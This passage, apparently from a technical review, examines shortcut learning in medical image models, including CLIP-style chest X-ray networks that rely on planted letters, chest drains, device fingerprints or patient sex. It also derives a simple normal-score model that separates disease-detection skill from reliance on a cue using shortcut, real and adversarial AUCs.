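By contrast, *From What to How* (2025) found CLIP more robust to spurious visual cues than linear classifiers, and larger CLIP models more robust than smaller ones. But CLIP did significantly worse when the distracting cue was text inside the picture. That weakness may apply to the X-ray experiment, whose symbols are letters, although a single letter on an X-ray is not much like a written word in a photograph.

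The choice of training data may matter more than whether a model learns from text. Sarridis, Kompatsiaris and Papadopoulos (2026), in *Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias*, tested 194 image-text models on pictures of cars in which both the background and a nearby object could mislead the model. They measured each model's accuracy on its worst combination of car, background and object. This accuracy was almost uncorrelated with the number of parameters (a rank correlation of 0.05) and moderately correlated with the amount of training data (0.41). Models trained on one carefully filtered collection averaged 78.7%, compared with 54.1% for models trained on an unfiltered collection of similar size. Wang and colleagues had found nearly the opposite about scale, that larger models did better and more data didn't help much, but both studies found that filtered data helped.

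### Shortcuts in medical image-text models

Medical models trained on images and reports show signs of shortcut use too. Sourget, Restrepo and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness and Robustness of CLIP-Based Models for Chest X-rays*, tested six of them on pneumothorax, a collapsed lung caused by air in the chest cavity. They compared cases where the patient already had a chest drain, the usual treatment, with cases where the patient had none. Their main measure was the adjusted area under the precision-recall curve, which is 0 for random predictions and 1 for perfect ones. Five of the six models scored 0.09 to 0.30 higher on the cases with drains.

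The paper's abstract says that all six models did worse without drains, but in its results CXR-CLIP is an exception. That model had an AUC of only 0.45 for pneumothorax on another dataset, so it had little ability to detect the condition in the first place. Training on reports may offer even less protection against drains than against planted symbols, because radiologists mention drains. A report on a treated pneumothorax can contain both "drain" and "pneumothorax", and a model trained to match images with such reports could easily learn to associate the two.

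Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues (2026) examined MedCLIP, one of the same six models, layer by layer in *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP*. They kept its image network fixed and attached 17 probes at successive depths. Each probe is a small linear classifier that predicts the diagnosis from the features at its depth. On NIH X-rays, the last probe had an AUC of 0.840 for pneumothorax among patients with drains and 0.812 among those without.

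The small gap is weak evidence of how much the model relies on drains. Each group contains both positive and negative patients, and either all of them have a drain or none do. A model that adds to the score whenever it detects a drain would raise the scores of both classes together and leave the AUC within the group unchanged. The drain labels for patients without pneumothorax are also unreliable, because a program assigned them. Pedersen and colleagues examined five images by eye and found that three had a drain the program had missed.

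Their main evidence is the probes' confidence, measured as the distance of the predicted probability from 0.5. Confidence stayed low until the thirteenth of the network's 16 blocks, then rose to between 0.35 and 0.41 for patients with pneumothorax but stayed below 0.25 for the others. They interpret the late rise as a sign of a shortcut because Boland and colleagues had seen confidence rise in late layers when they planted small squares. But confidence also rose for pneumothorax patients without drains, so signs of pneumothorax may simply become readable in the late layers.

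A comparison of X-rays from two makes of scanner in PadChest, a Spanish collection, showed no clear sign of a shortcut for cardiomegaly. The last probe's AUC was 0.917 for one make and 0.893 for the other, and the confidence curves were close together. For pneumothorax in the same collection, confidence rose early, as one might expect if the network used scanner noise, but one of the two makes had only four positive test images. More broadly, the probes were trained on hospital images with drains and scanner differences, so a probe could learn a shortcut that did not come from MedCLIP's own training on reports.

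Other work has examined what unwanted information the embeddings contain. Sourget and colleagues predicted patients' sex from the image embeddings of all six models, with AUCs between 0.86 and 0.97. In *What Do Medical Vision-Language Models Learn in Radiology?*, Bouaziz, Chebouba and Himeur (2026) recovered information related to an image's source from fixed embeddings, although they had only folder-like metadata and no verified hospital names. Sourget and colleagues point out that finding such information in the embeddings is not enough to conclude that a model uses it for a diagnosis.

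Bouaziz and colleagues also tested how well models trained on PadChest could match X-rays from another collection to their reports. The correct report, out of 6,800 entries, was among the top ten choices about 0.2% of the time, against 0.15% by chance. Many reports are nearly identical, which makes it harder to pick the right one. Still, if detailed report text is what protects a network from shortcuts, such a weak link between image and report gives little reason to expect that protection on outside images.

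Newer medical models answer written questions about an image, so the wording of the question can also provide shortcuts. According to *Do Medical Vision Language Models Actually See?* (2026), their accuracy on standard benchmarks overstates how well they reason from the image, because they also rely on cues in the text. If a question's wording gives away the answer, a model can be right without using the X-ray, and adding a symbol to the X-ray would not change its answer.

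## How can three AUC values be turned into a measure of reliance?

Reliance is how far the presence of a shortcut moves a network's score, other things being equal. A single AUC can't measure it, because the AUC also depends on how well the network detects the disease. Three AUCs for the same finding make it possible to roughly separate reliance from disease detection.

### Reading the pattern by eye

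Even a network that ignores the cue rarely has exactly the same AUC on all three test sets. For cardiomegaly, the supervised control of Palepu and Beam had AUCs of 0.840 on the real set, 0.843 on the shortcut set and 0.830 on the adversarial set. The AUC can also be lower on the shortcut set than on the adversarial set. For consolidation, it was 0.895 on the real set, 0.886 on the shortcut set and 0.902 on the adversarial set, so the symbol slightly lowered the network's output scores.

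A network that uses both the cue and the disease has AUCs that differ moderately across the three test sets. For cardiomegaly, for example, the fine-tuned CLIP-style network trained with symbols had AUCs of 0.830, 0.919 and 0.701.

At the extreme, a network that relies only on the shortcut has an AUC of about 0.5 on the real set, 1 on the shortcut set and 0 on the adversarial set. Zhang, Griner and colleagues (2023), in *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts*, deliberately built such networks, which they called "shortcut detectives". They suspected that image sharpness and contrast, which vary with the X-ray machine and its software, act as shortcuts in COVID-19 datasets. For sharpness, they took 46,894 X-rays with no abnormal finding, split them randomly into halves, changed the sharpness of one half and labelled that half positive. Because neither half contained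 disease, the network could only learn to detect the difference in sharpness. They trained other networks on contrast in the same way.

Each detective then had to pass a test on COVID-19 X-rays from Henry Ford Health in Michigan, where the positive and negative images came from the same hospitals and the same months. Five network designs and two cues gave ten results:

- On the unaltered X-rays, the AUCs were between 0.47 and 0.56.
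- With the cue on the COVID-positive X-rays, all ten AUCs were 1.00.
- With the cue on the COVID-negative X-rays, all ten were 0.00.

Zhang and colleagues point out that the AUC of 0.00 is as perfect a result as the AUC of 1.00, because only the label attached to the altered images had changed.

They then ran the detectives on other datasets. On COVIDx, a public collection, the sharpness detective had an AUC of 0.84 and the contrast detective 0.81, so any network trained on it could have used both cues. On three collections curated by medical professionals, the AUCs were between 0.45 and 0.56. A detective shows only that a cue is available in a dataset, but a diagnostic network trained on COVIDx probably used it. That network had an AUC of 1.00 on COVIDx's own test images and 0.57 to 0.61 on the other three collections. A network trained on the Henry Ford images had an AUC of 0.78 on its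 own test images and 0.75 to 0.79 elsewhere.

On the altered sets, the supervised network trained with symbols performed almost the same as a detective. Only its high AUC on the real set shows that it could also detect disease.

### A simple model of the scores

To quantify the patterns in between, suppose that scores are normally distributed with the same standard deviation for positive and negative X-rays, with or without the cue. Let the disease raise the mean score by d standard deviations and the cue raise it by b. Then d measures skill and b measures reliance.

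On the real set, the difference between the scores of a random positive and a random negative has a mean of d and a standard deviation of √2, since the variances of two independent scores add up. With F as the standard normal distribution function, the probability that this difference is above zero, which is the AUC, is F(d/√2). On the shortcut set, the positives also have the cue, so the mean difference is d + b. On the adversarial set, the negatives have it, and the mean difference is d − b. Therefore

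AUC(real) = F(d/√2)

AUC(shortcut) = F((d + b)/√2)

AUC(adversarial) = F((d − b)/√2).

The formula for the real set is standard. *Interpreting the concordance statistic of a logistic regression model* (Austin and Steyerberg, 2012) derives it for any measurement that is normally distributed in people with and without a condition. *Lognormal Lorenz and normal receiver operating characteristic curves as mirror images* describes the version with equal spread in both groups as perhaps the most common model of the ROC curve. The formulas for the shortcut and adversarial sets differ only by including the cue's shift.

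Two unknowns need two equations. Let z₁ and z₂ be the values at which F equals the shortcut AUC and the adversarial AUC. Then

d = (z₁ + z₂)/√2

b = (z₁ − z₂)/√2.

This leaves the real set as a check, because the model predicts that its AUC is F((z₁ + z₂)/2).

The raw scores don't have to be normal, as long as some transformation that keeps them in the same order would make all the groups normal with equal spread. Such a transformation leaves the AUC unchanged, as Hassanzad and Hajian-Tilaki (2024) note in *Methods of determining optimal cut-point of diagnostic biomarkers*. However, this means that b has no fixed meaning in terms of the network's output. For example, a b of 1 doesn't correspond to a particular rise in the predicted probability.

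### A worked example

The fine-tuned CLIP-style network trained with symbols is a good test case because none of its AUCs is 0 or 1. The estimates of d and b below are new calculations from the AUCs in the appendix of Palepu and Beam, who did not fit this kind of model.

For pleural effusion, the shortcut AUC of 0.974 gives z₁ = 1.943, and the adversarial AUC of 0.595 gives z₂ = 0.240. So d is 2.183/√2, or 1.54, and b is 1.703/√2, or 1.20. The average of z₁ and z₂ is 1.092, which predicts an AUC of 0.863 on the real test set, where the observed AUC is 0.853.

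| Finding | Shortcut AUC | Adversarial AUC | Skill (d) | Reliance (b) | Predicted real AUC | Observed real AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atelectasis | 0.726 | 0.567 | 0.54 | 0.31 | 0.650 | 0.637 |
| Cardiomegaly | 0.919 | 0.701 | 1.36 | 0.62 | 0.832 | 0.830 |
| Consolidation | 0.978 | 0.659 | 1.71 | 1.13 | 0.887 | 0.885 |
| Edema | 0.891 | 0.719 | 1.28 | 0.46 | 0.817 | 0.816 |
| Pleural effusion | 0.974 | 0.595 | 1.54 | 1.20 | 0.863 | 0.853 |

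The predictions are all slightly too high, but never by more than 0.013. For so crude a model, this is a close fit.

In the model, adding the effusion symbol (b = 1.20) to a negative X-ray with a median score raises that score above those of about 89% of negatives without the symbol. Adding the atelectasis symbol (b = 0.31) raises it above about 62%. A symbol with no effect would leave it above 50%.

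Applying the same formulas to the control, the CLIP-style network that went through the same training and fine-tuning on clean X-rays, gives a baseline. Its b is −0.12 for consolidation and between −0.05 and 0.02 for the other four findings. Subtracting the control's b raises the estimate for consolidation to 1.26 and lowers the one for effusion to 1.19, which reverses their order. The ranking of those two findings therefore means little, especially since each AUC from 234 X-rays is uncertain. Atelectasis still has the lowest estimate, 0.33.

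### Low skill can look like high reliance

The atelectasis symbol moves the score less than any of the others, though someone with only the adversarial AUCs would probably worry most about atelectasis, which has the lowest (0.567). That AUC is low because the network barely detects atelectasis. Its AUC on the real set was only 0.637, and the control's was only 0.642.

Pleural effusion has almost the same adversarial AUC, 0.595, even though the network detects it well, because the network relies on the symbol about four times as much as it does for atelectasis. An adversarial AUC depends only on d − b, so a small d can lower it as much as a large b. It drops below 0.5 exactly when b is larger than d.

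Removing the symbols from the training data could help a good deal with effusion. It would do little for atelectasis, where the network needs better training on the disease itself.

Whether atelectasis shows the least reliance depends on how reliance is defined. In *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) measure reliance on a shortcut relative to the genuine feature. They made artificial data with one feature of each kind, presented a trained network with 900 combinations of the two, and compared how closely its decisions followed each feature. A comparable ratio here, b/d, is lowest for edema (0.36), followed by atelectasis (0.56) and effusion (0.78). The ratio is useful for judging which feature would have more influence if the two conflicted. On its own, b is better for judging how much a stray symbol could harm the scores, and it doesn't rise merely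 because the network is bad at its task.

Hermann and colleagues also subtract the reliance of an optimal classifier, because a classifier that makes the best possible use of its training data relies on any cue that adds information. A network can therefore have a large b without having learned anything incorrectly, if the experimenters made the symbol informative in the training data.

### Alternatives to b

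The simplest alternative is to subtract the adversarial AUC from the shortcut AUC. *The Fairness of Risk Scores Beyond Classification* (Kallus and Zhou, 2019) defines a measure of the same form for comparing groups of people. One of its examples is a score trained on US criminal records, where higher is more favourable. The score's AUC was similar within each race, at 0.737 for Black people and 0.701 for white people. But Black people who had not reoffended outscored white violent reoffenders in 60.4% of pairs, while white people who had not reoffended outscored Black violent reoffenders in 81.3%. The AUCs within each group do not show this difference of about 0.21.

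The plain difference ranks the five findings in the table in the same order as b, from 0.159 for atelectasis to 0.379 for effusion. But it shrinks as skill grows, because an AUC can't go above 1. With b at 1, the model gives a difference of 0.52 for a network with no skill and 0.22 for one with a d of 2, even though the cue moves both networks' scores equally far.

With enough skill, the difference disappears. *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification* (Borkan, Dixon and colleagues, 2019) studies programs that flag toxic online comments and may give higher scores to comments that merely mention an identity, such as "gay" or "muslim". Two of its AUCs have the same structure as the shortcut and adversarial AUCs. In a simulated example, mentioning an identity raised a comment's score slightly, but the scores of toxic and harmless comments were so far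 apart that no AUC changed. The same happens in the symbol model, where all three AUCs round to 1.000 if d is 6 and b is 0.5.

Their remedy is to compare scores within a class. For the symbols, this would mean finding how often a random positive image with the symbol scores higher than a random positive image without it, then subtracting one half. In the model, the result is F(b/√2) − ½, which does not depend on skill. Doing the same for the negatives would show whether the symbol affects both classes equally. This method requires the individual scores, but published tables usually contain only AUCs.

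Other measures use a fixed cut-off. Boland and colleagues set it at 0.5 and compare the share of positives that a network catches when the cue points to the right answer (bias-aligned cases) and when it points to the wrong one (bias-conflicting cases). This has the advantage of counting missed diagnoses directly. Xing, Rasal and colleagues (2026), in *Generating Chest X-Ray Counterfactuals by Specialising Foundation Image Models*, count how many predictions change when only the suspected cue does. They used an image generator to switch the apparent direction of each X-ray between front-to-back and back-to-front. As they strengthened the link between direction and pleural effusion in the training data, the share of effusion predictions that changed rose from 11% to 47%, while the AUC on real images stayed between 0.72 and 0.84.

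Both measures are easier to explain to a doctor than b, but they depend on how close the scores are to the cut-off. If few scores are near it, even a large shift changes few predictions.

### Where the model breaks down

An AUC of exactly 1 or 0 corresponds to an infinite z, so the equations have no finite solution. The supervised network trained with symbols has such values for four of the five findings. For atelectasis, its AUCs of 0.999 and 0.002 give a b of 4.2. But an AUC that rounds to 0.999 could correspond to a z anywhere from 2.97 to 3.29, so the decimal in 4.2 is unreliable. The model also predicts a real AUC of 0.54, while the observed one is 0.867. We can conclude from the three values only that reliance is very large.

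The fit can also fail at less extreme values. After fine-tuning, the same supervised network had a shortcut AUC of 0.960 and an adversarial AUC of 0.060 for edema. The fit again predicts a real AUC of 0.54, but the observed value was 0.830.

The formulas may also be less accurate at high AUCs in general. Austin and Steyerberg simulated thousands of datasets and found the normal formulas very accurate up to an AUC of about 0.80 to 0.90, with larger errors when the measurements were skewed. They also tested the formulas on data from 9,298 heart attack patients, using age to predict death within 30 days. The actual AUC was 0.759, and the formulas gave 0.760 when they allowed for unequal spreads and 0.790 when they assumed equal ones. The shortcut AUCs for consolidation and effusion are both above 0.97, well beyond the range in which the formulas were most accurate.

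The symbol model still works when positives and negatives have unequal spreads, as long as the symbol only shifts the scores. The general formula replaces √2 with the square root of the sum of the two variances, which is then the same on all three sets, and the estimates of d and b use an average of the two spreads as their unit. If the symbol changes the spread, for instance by raising some patients' scores a lot and others' hardly at all, both z values move towards zero and the predicted real AUC is too low.

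Before fine-tuning, the CLIP-style network trained with symbols shows this kind of error. Its predicted real AUCs are too low for all five findings, by 0.03 or less for cardiomegaly, consolidation and edema, and by 0.06 for atelectasis. For pleural effusion, the AUCs on the altered sets are 0.903 and 0.098, which are nearly symmetric around 0.5, so the model estimates that the network has no skill and predicts a real AUC of 0.50, but the observed AUC is 0.649. Extra spread alone would have to be enormous to explain a gap this large.

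Alternatively, the symbol may interact with the disease, shifting the scores of positives and negatives by different amounts. If the real set is used to calculate d instead of as a check, the three AUCs give a separate shift for each class. For effusion, the shifts are 1.30 for positives and 2.37 for negatives, which average 1.83, the same as the single b. If the symbol outweighed the evidence from the lungs, so that every X-ray with the symbol got about the same high score, the shift would be smaller for positives, but only by d, which is 0.54. The actual difference is 1.07, which taken literally would mean that negatives with the symbol score higher than positives with it. More likely, the scores are also skewed, or the symbol also changes their spread. Three AUCs aren't enough to tell which, but histograms of the scores with and without the symbol, drawn separately for each class, probably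 would be.

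## How do the kind and strength of the shortcut change the result?

Palepu and Beam tested one kind of cue, a letter, at one strength. Strength here means how closely the cue goes with the label, measured as the share of positive training images that have the cue minus the share of negative ones that do. In their training X-rays it was 0.72 (81% minus 9%). It is 1 when every positive has the cue and no negative does, and 0 when the cue is equally common in both classes. Other experiments have varied the strength and replaced the letters with noise, squares, the patient's sex and the device that took the picture.

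### Noise and squares in every positive image

Boland and colleagues trained networks to tell chest X-rays with a pneumothorax from those with no abnormal finding, using 2,914 CheXpert images split equally between the two. In the most extreme version, the cue appeared in every positive training image and in no negative ones. The table gives the AUCs on test images where the cue was equally common in both classes and on clean test images.

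| Cue | Trained with the cue: cue in both classes | Trained with the cue: clean images | Control: cue in both classes | Control: clean images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | 0.489 | 0.491 | 0.709 | 0.754 |
| Square in a fixed place | 0.533 | 0.599 | 0.755 | 0.754 |
| Square in a varying place | 0.554 | 0.704 | 0.752 | 0.754 |

The network trained with noise performed at chance on both sets, so it had learned almost nothing about pneumothorax. The network trained with the moving square had an AUC of 0.704 on clean images, so it had learned a good deal, but its AUC fell most of the way to chance when some of the images had squares.

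When the square was present, the network apparently stopped distinguishing sick lungs from healthy ones, according to a rough calculation. The calculation assumes that half of each class has a square, and that the network scores every image with a square above every image without one. In half of the positive-negative pairs, only one image has a square, and the network ranks as many of these pairs correctly as incorrectly. In another quarter, neither image has a square, and the AUC should be about 0.704. For the overall AUC to be 0.554, the AUC in the last quarter, where both images have a square, must be about 0.51. If the square had only added a fixed amount to each score, that AUC would also have been about 0.704.

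The assumption behind this calculation is nearly correct. At a cut-off of 0.5, the network flagged 99.5% of the pneumothorax cases with a square but only 0.4% of those without one, even though its AUC on clean images was 0.704.

Testing on outside data would have done little to reveal the shortcut. On Boston X-rays without squares, the network trained with the moving square had an AUC of 0.688, compared with 0.737 for the control. A developer could easily have attributed that gap to ordinary differences between hospitals.

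The skin images gave the same order on clean test images, with scores of 0.498 after training with noise, 0.672 with the fixed square and 0.745 with the moving one, compared with 0.811 for the control. Noise probably did the most harm because it is easy to detect. It covers the whole image, and a network can pick it up without recognizing shape or position. Boland and colleagues probed successive layers and found overconfidence from the earliest layers for noise, but mainly in the later ones for the squares.

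The way training ended may have exaggerated the damage from noise. Boland and colleagues stopped each run once the loss on validation images had not improved for 15 rounds, and the cue was equally common in both classes of those images. Learning the cue makes that loss worse, so training may have stopped before the network learned much about lungs. In most real projects, the validation images share the shortcut, so learning it does not end training early in this way. For a larger network, DenseNet-121, the internal signs of shortcut use were much stronger when the validation images had the same correlation as the training images.

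### Weaker correlations

Boland and colleagues also lowered the correlation between cue and label to 95%, 85% and 75%. The next table gives two results for the chest X-rays at each level. The gap is the difference between the share of pneumothorax cases the network caught when the cue was present (bias-aligned) and the share it caught when the cue was absent (bias-conflicting). The AUC is from the test set where the cue is equally common in both classes.

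| Correlation in training | Noise: gap | Noise: AUC | Fixed square: gap | Fixed square: AUC | Moving square: gap | Moving square: AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1.000 | 0.489 | 1.000 | 0.533 | 0.991 | 0.554 |
| 95% | 0.939 | 0.579 | 0.912 | 0.597 | 0.791 | 0.595 |
| 85% | 0.745 | 0.621 | 0.735 | 0.625 | 0.423 | 0.661 |
| 75% | 0.445 | 0.681 | 0.387 | 0.686 | 0.201 | 0.718 |
| Control | 0.131 | 0.709 | 0.020 | 0.755 | 0.015 | 0.752 |

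At full correlation, the gap has reached its maximum, so the three cues are almost impossible to distinguish by it. At 85% correlation, the gap for the moving square is 0.423, just over half the gap for the other two. An experiment at full correlation can therefore show that a network is able to use a cue, but it is a poor way to compare cues.

The two measures also differ greatly in how much effect they show for weaker shortcuts. With noise at 75%, the AUC is only 0.028 below the control's, yet the network detects 88% of the cases with noise and 43% of those without. The AUC changes little because the noise helps the network rank some pairs of images correctly and misleads it on others, so much of the effect cancels out.

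*Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (2025) reports a similar decline with a different measure, based on heatmaps of the image regions that influence a network's output. This main measure of shortcut use fell as the training set included more cases in which the label and the suspected cue disagreed. One of the paper's alternative measures did not change significantly on CheXpert, possibly because the cues there are spread across the image.

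### When the cue damages the image

The control's gap of 0.131 for noise comes from image damage, not reliance on the shortcut. The control caught 94% of the pneumothorax cases with noise and 81% of those without, even though noise lowered its AUC. Noise seems to have raised the scores of both sick and healthy patients while making the two groups harder to tell apart.

On the skin images, noise had the opposite effect on the cut-off result. The control caught 86% of the malignant lesions in images without noise and 45% in images with it. Boland and colleagues report the size of each gap without its direction, so they list this drop as 0.409. The network trained with noise at 75% correlation has a gap of 0.253, and a reader comparing the two figures would conclude that noise affected this network less than it affected the control.

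The network trained with noise detected 92% of malignant lesions with noise and 67% of those without. Noise therefore raised its detection rate by 25 percentage points, while it lowered the control's by 41. The 66-point difference between these effects is a better indication of what training did. But it isn't a pure measure of reliance on the noise, because a network trained on noisy images may also learn to recognize lesions despite the noise. At 95% correlation, the same subtraction gives 137 points, which is more than reliance alone could change any detection rate.

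Image damage can therefore make reliance look larger or smaller than it is, depending on whether the damage raises or lowers the scores. Keeping the sign of each gap and subtracting the control's signed gap corrects for this, but it is better to choose a cue that leaves the control's results unchanged. The squares nearly do so, changing the control's detection rate by at most about one point on the X-rays and six on the skin images.

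### Why a balanced test set can look reassuring

A patient's sex does not damage an image, but a test for reliance on it can mislead in another way. Besides linking sex to pleural effusion in 95% of the training images, Müller and Berens set up two other tasks with equally strong links in *Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging*:

- In scans of the retina, the network had to detect drusen, which are small deposits under the retina. The cue was a planted filter that removes a narrow band of fine detail.
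- In pictures of handwritten digits, the network had to tell 0–4 from 5–9. The cue was whether the strokes were thin or thick.

For comparison, they also trained networks on rebalanced data, in which images from the rare combinations appeared more often so that the cue no longer predicted the label. The AUCs are averages over five training runs.

| Task and cue | Training data | Original set | Balanced set | Inverted set |
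|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effusion, sex | Correlated | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.46 |
| Effusion, sex | Rebalanced | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.84 |
| Drusen, filter | Correlated | 0.99 | 0.92 | 0.74 |
| Drusen, filter | Rebalanced | 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.90 |
| Digits, stroke | Correlated | 0.96 | 0.95 | 0.88 |
| Digits, stroke | Rebalanced | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.97 |

For effusion, the network trained on correlated data had an AUC of 0.79 on both the original and balanced test sets. Its reliance on sex lowered both AUCs. They were equal because the original set probably had little correlation between sex and effusion, so sex was of almost no use on either set. A tester who compared only these two results might wrongly conclude that sex made no difference. The drop is visible only in comparison with the rebalanced network, which had an AUC of 0.88.

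The simple model from the previous section can estimate where the missing 0.09 went. On a balanced set with equal numbers of men and women, half of the positive-negative pairs are of the same sex, and sex helps in as many of the others as it misleads. So

AUC(balanced) = ½ F(d/√2) + ¼ F((d + b)/√2) + ¼ F((d − b)/√2).

The inverted set has the same ingredients in other proportions. About 90% of its pairs are misleading, nearly 10% are of the same sex, and almost none are helpful. Fitting d and b to the AUCs of 0.79 and 0.46 gives a skill of about 1.6 and a reliance of about 1.9. This calculation is new, and it implies the following AUCs within the balanced set:

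- 0.99 for the quarter of pairs where sex helps
- 0.88 for the half where both patients are of the same sex
- 0.41 for the quarter where sex misleads

Together these average 0.79. The figure for patients of the same sex, 0.88, equals the rebalanced network's AUC on the whole balanced set. If the model is roughly right, training on correlated data did not make the network worse at detecting effusions, because it ranked same-sex pairs as well as the rebalanced network did, and its 0.09 drop in AUC came entirely from pairs of different sexes. The estimate is rough, since the inverted AUC varied by about 0.04 between training runs, which would put the same-sex figure anywhere between 0.86 and 0.90.

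Evidence from inside the network fits this account. The network reduced each X-ray to four numbers, two for predicting effusion and two for predicting sex. Müller and Berens tested what could be predicted from the two effusion numbers by comparing each X-ray with the 30 X-rays whose effusion numbers were most similar. This comparison predicted the patient's sex with 85% accuracy but effusion with only 68%. After rebalancing, accuracy was 67% for sex and 76% for effusion.

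Müller and Berens trained every network in the table to predict the cue as well as the disease, which probably increased the reliance on the cue because the shared layers had to extract sex from each X-ray. An ordinary effusion classifier isn't trained to predict sex and might rely on it less.

For drusen, the misleading score came from a different test set. None of the original scans had the filter, so the AUC of 0.99 could not show whether the network relied on it, just as clean X-rays could not show reliance on the letters. Here the balanced set did reveal a problem, as the AUC fell to 0.92. Image damage from the filter may explain part of that fall, because Müller and Berens did not test a network trained only on unfiltered scans. But the filtered scans kept enough detail for a diagnosis, since the best remedy, which combined rebalancing with a penalty for mixing disease and cue information,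 reached 0.99 on the balanced set and 0.98 on the inverted one.

The cue that was easiest to detect caused the smallest fall in AUC. Using the two numbers meant for the cue, the same comparison of similar images identified stroke thickness in the digit task with 100% accuracy, the filter in the drusen task with 95% and sex in the effusion task with 89%. Between the balanced and inverted sets, the AUC fell by 0.07 for digits, 0.18 for drusen and 0.33 for effusion. Effusion was the hardest of the three tasks, which left the most room for a cue to influence the ranking. The harm from a shortcut thus depends on how easy it is to detect compared with the disease, so a cue that is harmless in one task may dominate in another.

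### How strong does the correlation have to be?

Müller and Berens repeated the training with weaker and stronger correlations, always testing on an inverted set in which 95% of the images went against the training correlation. They report how much each remedy improved on the ordinary network:

- For digits, no remedy gave a substantial gain until more than 85% of the training images followed the correlation. The gains were about 0.05 to 0.10 at 95%, and the best remedies gained 0.25 to 0.30 at 98%.
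- For drusen, gains appeared at around 90% to 93% and reached 0.40 to 0.50 at 98%.
- For effusion and sex, several remedies already helped at between 70% and 85%.

Gains measure reliance only indirectly. A small gain may mean that the ordinary network hardly used the cue, or that the remedies did not work. A large gain is easier to interpret, because the ordinary network must have fallen at least that far short of what was possible. The sharp rise between 95% and 98% for digits is therefore good evidence that a small change in the training data can have a large effect when exceptions are already rare.

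Bender, Knopp and colleagues (2026), in *Photoacoustic device fingerprints induce bias in deep learning models*, varied the correlation in both the training and the test data. Photoacoustic imaging sends laser pulses into tissue and records the ultrasound that the tissue emits when it absorbs the light. Their images came from 295 people, some healthy and some with peripheral artery disease, a narrowing of the arteries that supply the legs. They used two devices of the same model, but broken sensors, noise and other quirks left a recognisable pattern in each device's images. Even after a five-step correction, a network could tell the devices apart with an AUC of 1.0. With six wavelengths of light, it still had an AUC of 0.98 on patches of 3 by 3 millimetres, about 1% of the image.

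They built nine training collections of 96 people, each with equal numbers of sick and healthy people and equal numbers of images from each device. The collections differed only in how strongly health status was linked to device, which they measured with the phi coefficient, φ. With these even splits, φ is the share of sick people whose images came from device 1 minus the share of healthy people whose images did. This is the same measure as the 0.72 for the letters, with a sign to show direction. At φ = 0.25, device 1 supplied the images of 30 of the 48 sick people and 18 of the 48 healthy people. At φ = 1, it supplied the images of all the sick people and none of the healthy ones.

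For testing they needed only one set of 64 people, 16 from each combination of device and health. Instead of drawing a new test set for each correlation, they changed how much each group counted. Let A₁₂ be the share of correctly ranked pairs in which the sick person comes from device 1 and the healthy one from device 2, and define A₂₁, A₁₁ and A₂₂ in the same way. Their formula then amounts to

AUC(φ) = ¼ [(1 + φ)² A₁₂ + (1 − φ)² A₂₁ + (1 − φ²)(A₁₁ + A₂₂)].

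At φ = 0, all four kinds of pair count equally, as in a balanced set. At φ = 1, only A₁₂ remains, and at φ = −1, only A₂₁. For a network that links device 1 with disease, these two ends correspond to a shortcut set and an adversarial set. The correspondence is imperfect because each end has a different group of 32 people, and chance differences between the groups could matter.

Networks trained without a correlation had a stable AUC across all test correlations. A network trained at φ = −0.5 did well only when the test data had the same correlation or a stronger one, and its AUC fell steadily as the correlation weakened and then reversed. Bender and colleagues found that at full correlation, the networks classified everyone from one device as sick and everyone from the other as healthy.

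The most useful result for anyone planning a study is that the share of correct diagnoses differed between the devices even at a training correlation of only 0.25 in either direction. At that strength, by the formula for a cue on its own, the device would give an AUC of 0.625, well below the roughly 0.77 that the networks achieved for the disease. The networks used the device anyway, presumably because it was much easier to recognise. A correlation of that size can also arise by chance. If a study randomly assigns 40 people, half of them sick, to two devices, the correlation will be at least 0.25 in either direction about one time in nine.

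The threshold of 0.25 may not hold for other devices or diagnoses. Bender and colleagues expect stronger correlations to be tolerable when device patterns are weaker or diagnoses are easier, which is consistent with the difference between the effusion and digit results. The two devices were also different versions of the device model, so two identical machines might be harder to tell apart.

### Several shortcuts at once

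Real datasets seldom contain just one shortcut. Fay and colleagues linked pleural effusion to both sex and age, with 90% of each class following each correlation. They also predicted age group from brain scans in which age was correlated with both sex and the study that supplied the scan. In a third experiment, they linked effusion only to sex and left age and other lung diseases as they naturally occurred. They report accuracy instead of AUC, so guessing would score 50%.

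| Task and planted correlations | Training data | Same correlations as in training | Balanced set | Inverted set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age group, with sex and study | Correlated | 89.6% | 66.6% | 42.9% |
| Age group, with sex and study | Rebalanced | 91.8% | 87.3% | 81.9% |
| Effusion, with sex and age | Correlated | 82.6% | 64.0% | 42.6% |
| Effusion, with sex and age | Rebalanced | 77.7% | 76.4% | 70.3% |
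| Effusion, with sex only | Correlated | 85.4% | 71.5% | 57.4% |
| Effusion, with sex only | Rebalanced | 74.2% | 71.4% | 69.4% |

In the last experiment, the problem does not show on the balanced set even with a comparison network, because the two networks' accuracies differ by only 0.1 points. On the inverted set they differ by 12 points. Rebalancing repeats a small number of images many times, which may have made the comparison network worse at the task and so cancelled the benefit of ignoring sex.

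Removing one shortcut did not solve the problem when there were two. An earlier method by some of the same researchers separates the disease from a single cue. They used it to train one network to ignore sex and another to ignore age, and the two networks averaged 51.0% on the inverted effusion set. Their new method, which handles both cues together, reached 70.4%, about the same as rebalancing.

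These inverted sets reverse both correlations at once, so low accuracy could mean that the network used sex, age or both. Separating the two cues requires one set that reverses the link with sex while keeping age balanced, and another that reverses the link with age while keeping sex balanced. The weighting method of Bender and colleagues could produce both from the network's existing scores, as long as the test data contain enough patients in each of the eight combinations of disease, sex and age.

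### One inverted set or a sweep?

One inverted set is usually enough to test a finished network for reliance on a known cue, provided that the experimenter also tests a comparison network on it. Inverted sets revealed the reliance in all three tasks of Müller and Berens and all three of Fay and colleagues, including cases where the results on the balanced set looked harmless. If the experimenter can add the cue to images, an adversarial set serves the same purpose with the same patients. The balanced set detects reliance poorly, but it is still worth reporting because it estimates how well the network would perform where the cue and the disease are unrelated.

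Once the classifier has scored the test images, varying the test correlation between device and disease takes almost no extra computation. A hospital that knows its own correlation can read the expected AUC from the curve. The curve is computed from four pairwise results, so plotting more points adds no evidence.

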